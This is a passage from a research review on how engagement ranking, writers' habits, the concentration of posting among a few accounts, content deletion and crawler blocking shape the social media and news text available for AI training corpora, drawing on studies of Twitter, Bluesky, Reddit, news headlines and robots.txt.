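Hardly any participants engaged with toxic or morally charged posts, so the engagement feed apparently did not reflect their tastes. Kellogg Insight attributes most engagement with such posts to small groups of very active users. The feed treated these users' reactions as a sign of popularity and showed the posts to everybody else. Toxicity was higher among posts from outside a participant's network. At its peak, 15.8% of those posts were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from accounts the participant followed.

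The third feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Toxicity fell partly because the score directly penalised toxic political posts, but the result still shows that a ranked feed doesn't have to be full of angry posts.

Outrage was also hard to separate from good argument. About 10% of the posts that a classifier marked as constructive also counted as moral outrage. These posts typically explained a political point carefully and then added a sentence of condemnation. A corpus builder who removed every outraged post would lose these constructive posts too.

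The paper's supplement also describes a pilot study. Among the 250 most-liked posts of one week in May 2024, 4.3% were toxic, compared with 2.9% of all posts. That is about eleven toxic posts instead of the expected seven, a difference that could easily arise by chance, so the pilot is useful only as an illustration.

The main experiment also has limits. It ran on Bluesky, whose users lean left, during an election, which is an unusually political period. Its engagement feed imitated those of large platforms but was much simpler.

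### What readers reward without an algorithm

In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) gathered all the posts with links to news sites on seven platforms in January 2024, more than ten million in total. They rated the quality of 11,520 sites by combining the judgments of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They compared each user's posts only with that user's other posts, so that differences between users in followers or posting habits couldn't produce the result.

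On all seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality sites drew more likes and reshares than the same user's links to better ones. The gap in engagement between the lowest and highest quality was about 7%. The pattern also held on Mastodon, which doesn't rank by engagement, so readers there must have produced it themselves. The effect of political lean, however, varied by platform, with conservative news doing better on conservative platforms and liberal news on liberal ones.

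People shared far more high-quality news than low-quality news, so high-quality news received far more engagement in total, despite the 7% advantage of low-quality news. A crawler that collected these links in proportion to their likes would collect mostly links to high-quality sources.

X was the only platform with data on views, and there the link between low quality and views was a fifth as strong as that between low quality and engagement. Readers engaged more with posts that had low-quality sources, but this did little to increase the audience, so one can't infer a selection ratio for views from a ratio for likes. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that X may have limited the reach of such posts, or that the people who reshare them may have few followers.

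The quality ratings describe whole sites rather than their tone, and a low-quality site can publish false claims in an even voice. The best-known study of wording is *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017) by Brady, Wills and colleagues, who analysed about 563,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. If these increases compound, a tweet with three such words would get 1.7 times as many retweets as a tweet with none.

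Other researchers have disputed this result. In *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021), Burton, Cruz and Hahn found that the model predicted retweets in new data no better than a deliberately absurd model based on how often the letters X, Y and Z appear in a tweet. In the same year, Brady and Van Bavel again found a positive association, though a smaller one, in a pre-registered replication and a meta-analysis. Milli and colleagues object that studies like these don't control for whom users follow, so emotional tweets may do well because people have chosen to follow emotional accounts. Differences in exposure are a problem here too.

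Experiments with headlines avoid both problems. The news site Upworthy used to write several headlines for the same story, show them to visitors at random, and keep the one that drew the most clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed these tests in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), using data on about 105,000 versions of headlines and packages, with 370 million impressions and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it. One more negative word would raise the overall click rate from 1.54% to about 1.58%.

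This is the strongest evidence that readers respond to the wording itself, because the story and the audience were the same for every version. It is weaker evidence about outrage, because words expressing sadness increased clicks while words expressing anger had no clear effect. Clicking is also private, unlike sharing a post with friends, so readers might click on sad news but share news that angers them.

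### Does the type of platform matter?

Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026), in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, argue that an algorithm's effect depends on how a platform connects its users. On real platforms the algorithm and the network come together, so the researchers simulated four networks that resembled Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok. They ran each with a chronological feed and with a feed that put popular messages first. Every message had a quality score between −1 and 1.

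On the Reddit-like network, the choice of feed made no difference. On the Facebook- and Twitter-like networks, ranking by popularity slightly improved the average quality of what simulated users saw, for example from 0.42 to 0.48 on the Twitter-like one. On the TikTok-like network, where any message can reach anyone, it lowered average quality from 0.38 to 0.03. The winners there were the messages that happened to come first, whether good or bad, and the average in single runs varied from −0.24 to 0.44. This is an extreme case of the cumulative advantage that Salganik, Dodds and Watts observed in their music market.

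The result for Reddit is hard to accept as a description of the real site. In the simulation, 99.2% of messages on the Reddit network reached no reader under either feed, so the algorithm could change very little. On the real Reddit, Moehring found that a post's position affects how many comments it gets.

The gains on the Facebook- and Twitter-like networks also depend on the assumption that users reshare a message only if its quality exceeds their personal minimum, which made popularity informative about quality from the start. The users that Mosleh and colleagues observed slightly favoured lower quality. The simulation has no variable for outrage or certainty, so it can't show which tone ranking would favour, but its results are a reason not to apply a ratio from Twitter to every other site.

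### Certainty and performance

In the comparisons of ranked and chronological feeds above, participants and classifiers judged posts for emotion, politics, hostility and toxicity, but not for how certain they sounded. These studies therefore give no selection ratio for certainty.

*Certainty in Language Increases Consumer Engagement on Social Media* (Pezzuti, Leonhardt and Warren, 2021) found that companies' posts on Facebook and Twitter drew more engagement when they contained more words that express certainty. The finding may not extend to other kinds of writing, since readers don't expect advertisers to hedge.

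Overconfidence is easier to detect in sport, where predictions can be checked within hours. In *Pundits: The Confidence Trick* (2013), Smith and Wooten compared people who predicted results on Twitter and found that confident language went with a larger gain in followers than accuracy did. People have a similar worry about training data, but the study measured followers rather than likes, and fans may enjoy a confident prediction without believing it. Applying the result to medical advice or programming questions would be a mistake, because readers there have more reason to care whether an answer works.

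A ranking algorithm could plausibly add to such an effect. A firm but wrong statement invites corrections, which X's formula counts like any other replies. But a firm, correct answer may end a discussion and so get fewer replies than a vague one. Without a measurement, we can only guess whether ranking strengthens or weakens the effect.

Researchers have measured performative register even less. None of these studies classified posts as performative, so they don't show how much ranking favours such posts. The closest evidence comes from Efstratiou and colleagues, who found that agitating accounts gained reach and conventional news outlets lost it. But agitation is only one kind of performance, and their measure would miss others, such as a staged story about a kind stranger on a train. The Upworthy tests don't fill the gap, because Upworthy's editors wrote every version to attract clicks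 and the tests only compare those versions with each other.

The table puts the results together. "Ranking" marks a difference between ranked and chronological feeds, and "readers" marks a difference in how people reacted.

| Trait | Direction and source | Size | Platform | Strength of design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | Up, ranking | +0.47 standard deviations | Twitter, 2023 | Good: both feeds for the same users (Milli and colleagues) |
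| Out-group animosity | Up, ranking | 8.5% to 11.6% of tweets, odds × 1.4 | Twitter, 2023 | Good: same audit |
| Moral outrage | Up, ranking | About +37% before the election, up to +80% after | Bluesky, 2024 | Strong: randomised, but with a purpose-built feed (Brady, Doyle and colleagues) |
| Happiness | No clear change, ranking | +0.02 standard deviations | Twitter, 2023 | Good: same audit as for anger |
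| Extreme parties | Less than moderate parties, ranking | Varies by country | Twitter, 2020 | Strong for reach, but no measure of tone (Huszár and colleagues) |
| Low-quality news | Up, readers | About +7% engagement | Seven platforms, 2024 | Moderate: observational, same user's posts compared (Mosleh and colleagues) |
| Moral-emotional words | Up, readers and ranking mixed | About +20% retweets per word at first, less in later work | Twitter | Weak: observational and disputed |
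| Negative words | Up, readers | +2.3% clicks per word | Upworthy | Strong: randomised headlines, but clicks only |
| Certainty | Up, readers; unknown for ranking | No comparable figure | Facebook and Twitter | Weak: companies and sports pundits |
| Performative register | Unknown | Not measured | None | Indirect evidence from agitating accounts only |

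## How writers and publishers adapt to ranking

Ranking can also affect text that never appears in a feed. A columnist who notices that angry posts do well on X may start writing angrier columns, and a crawler can read those on the newspaper's site even if X blocks crawlers. This changes the mix of writing before any selection ratio applies. There is fairly good evidence that reactions change how people write, but much less evidence that ranking is responsible.

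### Learning from likes

Psychologists explain the effect of reactions with reinforcement learning, the theory that people and animals repeat actions that turn out better than they expected. The difference between the reward they get and the reward they expected is called the prediction error. In the simplest version, the learner corrects the expectation by a fraction α of that error:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward − old expectation)

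Suppose someone expects 5 likes for any post, the learning rate α is 0.2, and an angry post gets 15 likes. The person now expects 7 likes for an angry post and still 5 for a calm one, so an angry post looks like the better choice. If angry posts keep getting 15 likes, the person's expectation approaches 15 and each result surprises them less. Newcomers should therefore change their behaviour more than people who have posted for years.

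Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested this on Twitter. They trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets that annotators had labelled for moral outrage, drawn from five public controversies. They then collected the tweet histories of 7,331 users, 12.7 million tweets in all. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less political on average, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines forcibly removed from an overbooked plane.

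The researchers compared how much outrage users tweeted each day with the likes and shares their outrage had earned the day before. They adjusted for how much each user tweeted, follower count, feedback on other tweets, and the past week's outrage. When feedback for outrage doubled, users expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. For someone who posts ten outraged tweets a day, that is about one extra tweet every four days. The effect was weaker in users with longer histories, as the theory predicts, so many of them may have made their larger adjustments before the period the model measures.

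When users' outrage drew more feedback than its average for the past week, both the Kavanaugh and United groups expressed more outrage the next day. When it drew less, the Kavanaugh group cut back, but the United group showed no reliable change. Brady and colleagues suggest that people notice likes more easily than their absence. If so, one unusually popular angry post could make its author angrier for some time, because the ordinary posts that follow wouldn't fully reverse the effect.

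Tweet histories can't show that likes caused the outrage, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 120 participants each. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new social network. Then, in each of 30 rounds, they chose one of two ready-made tweets to post, one outraged and one neutral, and saw how many likes it got. In the first experiment, outraged tweets got more likes on average. Among participants who had first scrolled through calm tweets, the odds of choosing the outraged tweet rose by about 10% per round.

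Among participants whose feed had been three-quarters outraged, the odds of choosing the outraged tweet rose by only 4% per round, but they had started higher. In the first round, before receiving any likes, they already preferred the outraged tweet by about five to one because they had copied the accounts in their feed. The Twitter data showed a similar pattern. Users surrounded by politically extreme accounts expressed more outrage, regardless of their own politics, and reacted less to likes. Through copying, a rewarded style can also spread to writers whose own posts never did well.

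In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for participants with a calm feed, and those participants learned to post neutral tweets at least as readily as the others learned to post outraged ones. Learning from likes therefore doesn't inherently favor anger, and a forum whose users upvote careful answers should get more of them. The experiments show that people can learn a tone from likes, but they don't show how far people would change their own prose, because participants were trying to collect likes and chose between tweets that other people had written.

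### How often people post

Likes also affect how often people post. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, borrowed a model of how fast a laboratory animal presses a lever for food. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means missing likes, and the more likes a person usually gets, the more each hour of waiting costs. One simple way to write this is to let τ be the gap between posts, C the person's sensitivity to effort, and R the average reward per unit of time:

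total cost = C/τ + Rτ

The total is lowest when the gap between posts is τ = √(C/R). In this version, a person whose average reward quadruples should post twice as often, and a 1% rise in reward should shorten the gap by about 0.5%.

The researchers fitted their model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For about 70% of Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. A 1% rise in reward was associated with a 0.34% shorter gap between posts, and the gap differed by about 18%, or eight hours, between periods of low and high reward. In an experiment, 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes, and the researchers changed the number of likes they received halfway through. Participants took about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce.

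The model does not include tone, but it implies that a site's mix of tones can change even if no writer's style does. If angry writers get more likes than calm ones, they will post more often. An 18% shorter gap between posts means about 1.2 times as many posts. If only angry writers received the extra likes, the odds that a post is angry would rise by up to the same factor.

Lindström and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people wrote worse posts after receiving negative evaluations, whereas learning theory predicts better ones. Downvotes can push bad posts down the page, but they may not teach people to write better ones.

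None of these results isolates the effect of ranking, since people give likes in chronological feeds too. Ranking probably strengthens this learning, because it gives some posts a far larger audience than others. Brady and colleagues measured outrage only on Twitter, so their study can't show whether people who learned an angrier tone there also used it on their blogs.

### Two decades of headlines

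The transfer is less doubtful for news headlines, because publishers usually write them for their own sites and for social media at once. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) analysed about 40 million headlines. Roughly 9 million came from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Times of India* and ABC News Australia over the two decades from 2000. The other 30 million came from news sites in 20 countries, starting in 2010.

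A traditional headline, such as the *Guardian*'s "Shell's future in Nigeria in doubt", gives the main fact in as few words as possible. Clickbait withholds that fact. One headline from Upworthy, the site whose headline tests showed that negative words draw clicks, describes a librarian who refused to lend books to a child because of his skin colour, and ends "That Backfired For Her", so the reader has to click to learn how. Headlines like this tend to be long and conversational, with many pronouns and words such as "what" and "why".

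News headlines moved towards this style on most features the researchers counted. They grew by about a quarter of a word per year, which would add up to five words over two decades. Verbs, pronouns and question words became more common. Headlines without a full sentence, which made up about half of those in the *New York Times* in 2000, became rarer. Negative headlines increased and positive ones decreased.

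Outlets rated highly reliable changed about as much as those with middling ratings, although the researchers left out the lowest-rated ones. A corpus builder therefore can't avoid the newer style just by choosing respectable newspapers. Negative headlines increased more at right-leaning outlets than at others.

The collection of news sites is flawed because its mix of outlets varies from year to year, but the main trends remained when the researchers kept only outlets with at least 500 headlines every year. The Australian headlines may also be unreliable, because whoever compiled them might have taken the words from web addresses.

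*Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* (Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt, 2022) used language models to label the emotions in 23 million headlines published from 2000 to 2019 by 47 outlets popular in the United States. The shares of headlines expressing anger, fear, disgust and sadness grew, and the share of emotionally neutral headlines fell.

Even a complete change of headline style would directly alter only a few per cent of the tokens in a training corpus, because a headline has perhaps ten or fifteen words and an article several hundred. The effect would be larger if the articles had changed in the same way, but counts of words in headlines don't measure that.

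### Why headlines changed

Upworthy's rise and fall is the best evidence that platforms were responsible for the shift towards clickbait. As Nickl and colleagues recount, its stories flooded Facebook in 2013, when the news feed favoured posts that drew many clicks. Facebook then gave more weight to other signals, such as comments and time spent reading, and Upworthy lost visibility and business. Ranking clearly determined whether its style was profitable. But Upworthy is only one company, and headlines elsewhere kept moving towards clickbait after Facebook began favouring clicks less.

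Several rival explanations each fit some of the changes better than others. Print limited the length of a headline and the web doesn't, which would explain why headlines became longer but not why they became more negative, because Nickl and colleagues found that negativity hardly depended on length. A general drift towards informal writing could account for the change in pronouns, but it explains the negativity poorly, since the titles of scientific preprints became more positive over the same period.

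Publishers also write headlines for search engines. This might favour longer headlines and question words, because people type questions into search boxes. But it should discourage headlines that hide their subject, such as "That Backfired For Her", because people are unlikely to search for those words. Nickl and colleagues had no data on search traffic, so the size of search's effect on headlines is unknown.

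Wars, financial crises and bitter elections could have made the news more negative, but they can't easily explain a change in grammar. The same general trends also appeared across sections of the *New York Times*, including sports, so they weren't caused simply by a shift in coverage from sport to politics. The news within each section could still have become worse.

Competition for clicks is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from ranking, because publishers compete partly on social platforms. The *New York Times*, like Upworthy, has tested alternative headlines on its readers. A newspaper can run these tests on its own home page and learn to write clickbait from them without Facebook. Habit also affects how headlines are written. In one study that Nickl and colleagues cite, journalists who rewrote headlines for online readers made them longer, even though the longer versions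 got no more clicks.

Rozado and colleagues trace the rise in negativity from 2000, four years before Facebook existed, so platforms may have sped up the trend but can't have started it. Angry headlines also became more common, although angry words had no clear effect on clicks in Upworthy's tests, so clicks alone may not explain the increase. Publishers may have wanted shares as well as clicks, or they may have been reporting angrier politics.

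A better test would compare publishers that depended heavily on Facebook with those that didn't, before and after Facebook changed its ranking. Nickl and colleagues used the year of publication as their only predictor, and they say they can't identify the cause from their data. Extending the series to the present would add another problem, because some recent headlines are machine-written. For now, the data support the view that publishers adapted to competition for attention online, but not the view that the whole change since 2000 is an effect of engagement ranking.

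### A few accounts write most of the posts

A corpus is a sample of texts rather than people, so if a few people write most of the posts, their habits dominate the corpus even if every post is equally likely to be included.

Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, measured how unevenly users comment on Naver News, South Korea's largest news site. They collected 260 million comments that 6.2 million users wrote between 2008 and 2020 under each day's most-read articles. The most active 10% of commenters wrote half of the comments, and the least active 50% wrote 15%. The top 1% alone wrote about 24% to 31%. These figures exclude people who never comment.

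The researchers then used a classifier to label a sample of comments from each group.

| Commenters | Civil | Uncivil | Hateful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least active 40% | 61.0% | 33.2% | 5.8% |
| Top 10%, without the top 1% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Top 1% | 40.0% | 44.8% | 15.2% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much concentration matters, assuming that everyone outside the top 10% writes like the least active 40%. If each person counted equally, about 41% of the commentary would be uncivil or hateful. Because active people write more, the actual share is about 49%, so the odds are 1.4 times as high. Ranking had about the same effect on hostility towards political opponents in the audit of 806 Twitter users, although the two studies measured different things.

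Naver didn't personalise its list of most-read articles, so personalised feeds can't explain the pattern. But Kim and Noh found that comments were more concentrated under more popular articles and in the weeks before elections. A sample of less popular articles would probably show a smaller effect.

In *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, Kim, Guess and colleagues (2021) included the silent majority by comparing real comments on news organisations' Facebook posts with comments that a nationally representative sample of Americans wrote on the same posts. According to Kim and Noh, the study found more toxic comments among highly engaged users.

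Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, report that only 3.1% of active Reddit accounts posted a severely toxic comment over 18 months, but that these accounts produced 33.3% of all content. On average, they posted about 16 times as much as other accounts. The 33.3% includes everything those accounts wrote, so it isn't the share of Reddit content that is toxic. The 3.1% also depends on a strict threshold, and it rises to 33.1% of accounts with the loosest one the researchers tried.

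Frequent posters are also more likely to cross any such threshold by chance. If every comment had the same 1-in-10,000 chance of severe toxicity, an account with 10 comments would have a 0.1% chance of joining the toxic group, and one with 5,000 comments a 39% chance. The Reddit figures show that a few accounts write a lot, but not that they are ruder per comment. The Korean study is better evidence for that because it compares shares of comments.

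The concentration of posting among a small share of users depends partly on ranking, since people who get more likes post more often. It is high on video platforms too. Axios' *Only half of TikTok users actually post on the platform, report finds* (2024) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which the top 25% of adult American TikTok users produced 98% of the public videos.

In some countries, fewer people now contribute to social media. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reports in *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles* that 49% of adult social media users post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, compared US national election surveys from 2020 and 2024 and found that people reported posting less about politics on Facebook and X. Those with the strongest feelings for one party and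 against the other still posted the most.

The mix of people who post can also change quickly. Törnberg estimates that Democratic voters led Republicans in posting on X by about 45 percentage points in 2020, and that Republicans had a small lead by 2024, although Democrats still slightly outnumbered Republicans among the site's users. Posts from those two years could therefore differ in language even if no one had changed their style.

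## What gets deleted, lost or closed to crawlers

A page may disappear, or its site may block crawlers, before a crawler reaches it. These losses include both text that nobody noticed and text that drew a lot of attention.

### How quickly text disappears

SalahEldeen and Nelson (2012), in *Losing My Revolution*, collected pages, images and videos that people had shared on social media about six events, including the H1N1 flu outbreak and the Egyptian revolution. About 11% of these items had disappeared after a year and 27% after two and a half years. The loss was close to linear:

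percentage lost = 4.2 + 0.02 × age in days

The formula's second term adds about 7 percentage points a year to the predicted loss. *Resurrecting My Revolution* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) repeated the test a year later and found that the formula was off by about 4 points on average. It also found that 10.3% of the posts that had contained the links were missing. About 6.5% of the shared items had come back online after going missing.

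Two later studies followed tweets from the moment of posting. In *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022), Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues collected every tweet from one second of each hour for a day, checked for them again on the following days, and used archived tweet IDs for other time spans. Pew Research Center collected nearly five million tweets in the spring of 2023 for *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) and checked them daily until mid-June.

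| Time since posting | Gone (Pfeffer and colleagues) | Gone (Pew Research Center) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 2–3%, deletions only | 1% |
| 1 day | 6.1% | 3% |
| 1 week | – | 10% |
| 10 days | 10.8% | – |
| 1 month | 15.6% | 15% |

The studies' results differ for the first day, for no obvious reason, but are close after a month. For older tweets, Pfeffer and colleagues fitted a curve in which the share still available is 0.46 + 0.40 × e^(−0.0017 × days), or 68% after one year and 48% after five. The curve levels off at 46%, but their data covered only five years, so that floor is an extrapolation. In a separate test, slightly more than half of tweets from 2011 to 2014 were missing by 2022.

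For a training corpus, the age of a post when a crawler first fetches it matters most. If crawlers first tried to fetch each tweet at a random moment in its first month, the Pew figures imply that about 11% would already be gone. Tweets that disappear after being fetched remain in the snapshot.

In the other half of the Pew study, researchers drew almost a million web pages from Common Crawl's snapshots for 2013 to 2023 and tried to open them in October 2023. A quarter were gone, including 38% of those from 2013. Of all the pages, 16% had vanished from sites that still worked, and 9% were on sites that had vanished entirely. Common Crawl had already saved the missing pages, so a team that used its old snapshots, as the *Olmo 3* team did, could still train on them. A company that crawled the web afresh in 2023 would have missed them. The study doesn't show how many pages vanished before any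 crawler found them.

### Do engaging posts last longer?

In the Pew sample, missing tweets tended to come from newer accounts with few followers, and more than half of the tweets from accounts with the default profile picture were gone. In 60% of cases, a tweet was missing because the owner had deleted the account or made it private, or Twitter had suspended it. Among replies, 12% were missing, compared with 18% of tweets overall.

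Users' own deletions also seem to leave the more engaging posts online. Bhattacharya, Ghosh and Ganguly (2022), in *Analyzing Regrettable Communications on Twitter*, followed more than 200,000 active English-language users for four weeks in August 2015. The tweets that users later deleted had been less likely to get a response, and the responses they did get were more often negative. People may delete posts because nobody answers, but early deletion would also lead to fewer responses, since a tweet that is online for only ten minutes has little time to collect replies.

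The deleted tweets also contained more swearing. Annotators judged 16 of 100 deleted tweets to be regrettable, compared with 6 of 100 that stayed up. If users delete 11% of tweets, the overall rate that Bhattacharya and colleagues give, then about 75% of regrettable-looking tweets survive, compared with 90% of the rest, a selection ratio of about 0.84. The true ratio is probably closer to 1 because the researchers excluded superficial deletions, so the deletions they studied made up less than 11% of all tweets. The sample of 200 tweets is also small.

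In a survey of 191 people for *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy* (2020), 82% had deleted a post, and 35% of the deletions they reported came more than a week after posting. A crawler has a reasonable chance of reaching these posts before they are deleted.

Suspensions work differently, because a platform can suspend an account with a huge audience. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023) compared tweets the Internet Archive had saved in real time with what was still on Twitter in October 2021. In a control sample of 3.48 million tweets from 2020, 61% survived, close to what the curve from Pfeffer and colleagues would predict. Suspensions caused about half of the losses. An earlier study, *I Wish I Didn't Say That!* (2013), found that users had deleted 85% of the missing tweets by hand and that deleted accounts explained only 2.6%. The studies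 cover different time spans, but they suggest that Twitter's decisions came to matter more as moderation grew stricter.

The ratios below follow from the survival rates that Elmas reports.

| Tweets | Survival rate | Compared with | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets that started a US trend in 2020 | 62.5% | Control sample, 61% | 1.02 |
| Hate speech in tweets about the iPhone | 56% | All iPhone tweets, 69% | 0.8 |
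| Immigrants as a threat | 45.6% | Immigrants as victims, 65.5% | 0.7 |
| QAnon, a conspiracy theory | 15% | Control sample, 61% | 0.25 |

On average, tweets on trending topics, which Twitter showed to a wide audience, lasted about as long as ordinary ones. But about a fifth of the trends had lost more than half of their tweets. Trends that right-leaning users promoted tended to lose more.

Hostile tweets disappeared faster in some collections but not all. On controversial topics, hate speech and negative tweets mostly survived at the same rate as other tweets. Among the QAnon tweets, the share of hate speech rose by 5.4 percentage points after the losses. Elmas suggests that Twitter removed the believers, who may have written about the theory with enthusiasm, and left the people who attacked it. Moderation aimed at false claims can therefore make the remaining text angrier. The study's detectors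 flagged insults, threats and negative words, so the results don't show how much polite moral outrage survived.

Suspending an account also removes other users' retweets of its posts. When Twitter suspended Donald Trump's account, every retweet of his posts disappeared until the company restored the account in 2022. If an account has one post with 50,000 retweets and another with none, suspending it removes both posts and all 50,000 retweets, so far more copies of the popular post are lost.

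### What moderators remove and archivists keep

Volunteer moderators on Reddit remove posts and comments from their own communities. For *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), researchers collected comments as people posted them and checked each one again after 24 hours. Between May 2016 and March 2017 they found 4.6 million that moderators had removed, or about 15,000 a day. Reddit replaces the text of a removed comment with a short marker, so a crawler that arrives a day later can't read it. The replies usually stay, so angry answers can remain online after the comment that provoked them is gone. Archives that copy Reddit in real time, such as Pushshift, can keep both the comment and its replies.

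Moderation has also changed over the years. According to *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024), the average subreddit had fewer than 0.03 removed comments in each year before 2015, 197 in 2015, and between 606 and 845 in each of the next five years. The total number of comments did not jump in 2015, so the paper attributes the rise to AutoModerator, a tool that removes posts using rules moderators write. The averages before 2015 are so low that the data may have failed to record removals. Either way, one can't assume that Reddit threads from 2012 and 2018 went through the same filter.

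These counts don't show whether moderators remove popular comments more often than unpopular ones. A popular comment has more readers who might report it, but its author may have learned what the community accepts.

People expect contentious posts to disappear and save them, which gives those posts a better chance of being preserved. In *Understanding Web Archiving Services and Their (Mis)Use on Social Media*, Zannettou, Blackburn and colleagues (2018) studied 21 million addresses saved on archive.is, where users choose what to store. News and social media posts were the most common kinds of content. On Reddit, bots in communities devoted to "drama" saved other communities' quarrels before moderators could remove them. The Wayback Machine mostly uses crawlers to choose pages, and an earlier study cited by Zannettou and colleagues found that its collection favours prominent pages.

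Saved copies affect a training corpus only if somebody collects them, and Zannettou and colleagues didn't check whether anyone had. They also didn't count the uncontroversial threads that nobody saved, so controversial ones may be a tiny part of what survives.

Popularity therefore seems to protect posts from some kinds of loss and expose them to others. A simple study would compare posts with known numbers of likes, by the same author and on the same subject, and record which were still online a month later. Nobody appears to have published one, either for likes in general or for confident and performative posts.

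### How sites keep crawlers out

In robots.txt, a site can set different rules for different crawlers. The line "User-agent: CCBot" names Common Crawl's crawler, and "Disallow: /" below it closes the whole site to that crawler. OpenAI's crawler for training data is GPTBot. A newspaper can therefore admit Google's search crawler, which brings readers, and refuse the ones that collect text for AI models.

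The best-known AI crawlers mostly obey robots.txt, though others may not. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies that found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed robots.txt as written.

A site can also enforce its restrictions by refusing any request that carries a certain crawler's name. If it requires readers to log in, a crawler without an account receives only a login form. Many platforms also offer an API, an interface through which other programs can request posts in bulk, usually for a fee and under a contract. A company can also buy a licence to train on the text.

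Twitter's developer agreement, as Pfeffer and colleagues quoted it in 2022, required anyone who stored tweets to delete any that had since disappeared from Twitter. A corpus built under such terms should lose posts after collection, while an old Common Crawl snapshot keeps them.

In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched the robots.txt files of the million most-visited websites. About 10.6% disallowed GPTBot and 9.5% disallowed CCBot, compared with 4.0% for Google's search crawler. Popular sites were stricter, with 25.2% of the thousand most visited disallowing GPTBot. If heavily read sites also contain more engaging writing, the restrictions fall more heavily on engaging text, but the study didn't measure that.

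Many more sites forbid crawling in their terms of service, which crawlers don't read, than in robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an earlier audit of C4, a widely used corpus made from Common Crawl. The audit found that terms of service restricted the collection of 45% of the corpus, while robots.txt restricted only 5%.

### Social platforms sell or keep their posts

The large platforms have closed most of the easy ways to collect their posts. In 2024, Reddit licensed its content to Google and OpenAI and changed its robots.txt to disallow crawlers that had no agreement with it. Stack Overflow, the main site of the Stack Exchange network, made deals with the same two companies. Stack Exchange also put its free data dump behind a login and asked users not to train language models on it.

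Other platform owners train on their users' posts themselves. xAI trains its Grok models on public posts from X, and in 2025 X barred developers who use its API from training general-purpose models on those posts. Meta trains on adults' public posts and comments from Facebook and Instagram, and began doing so in the European Union in May 2025. LinkedIn began training on its European members' data in November 2025, unless they opted out. YouTube lets channel owners allow outside companies to train on their videos, but this permission is off by default. Google has trained its own models on YouTube material.

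The experiments that found more anger in ranked feeds took place on Twitter and Bluesky, yet an open corpus made from Common Crawl will contain little of what people now post on X. Closing a platform to crawlers can change a corpus's average tone even if it removes angry and calm posts alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of the documents come from a platform where 15% of posts express outrage and the rest come from sites where 3% do, so that 5.4% of all the documents express outrage. If the platform blocks crawlers, that share falls to 3%, and only the platform's owner and its customers can still train on the angrier mix.

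Reddit is suing companies that it says took its posts without paying. It sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging among other things that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times. Judge Trina Thompson found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement and rejected its attempt to keep Reddit's five claims in federal court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). The case goes back to a state court, which still has to decide whether Anthropic broke the agreement.

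In a separate suit, Reddit accuses SerpApi, a company that copies search results, of taking Reddit posts from Google's results pages rather than Reddit's own servers and supplying them to Perplexity, an AI search company. A federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* reported the ruling on 3 August 2026. Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* later reported that Perplexity had given up trying to have Proskauer Rose defend it because the firm had once represented Reddit.

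The law here is unsettled. Google brought a similar claim against SerpApi, and a judge dismissed it in July 2026 but allowed Google to file again. Mike Masnick criticized Reddit's suit in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), arguing that users, not Reddit, hold the copyright in their posts, and that none of the companies Reddit sued had signed its agreement with Google.

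How a company gets Reddit's text probably affects which text it gets. A licence can cover whole threads, including comments that hardly anybody read. A company that copies search results gets only the posts that a search engine ranked highly for some query, which adds another ranking stage with different criteria from those of Reddit's voters. Nobody outside these companies can compare the text obtained in these two ways.

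### Which news sites refuse AI crawlers

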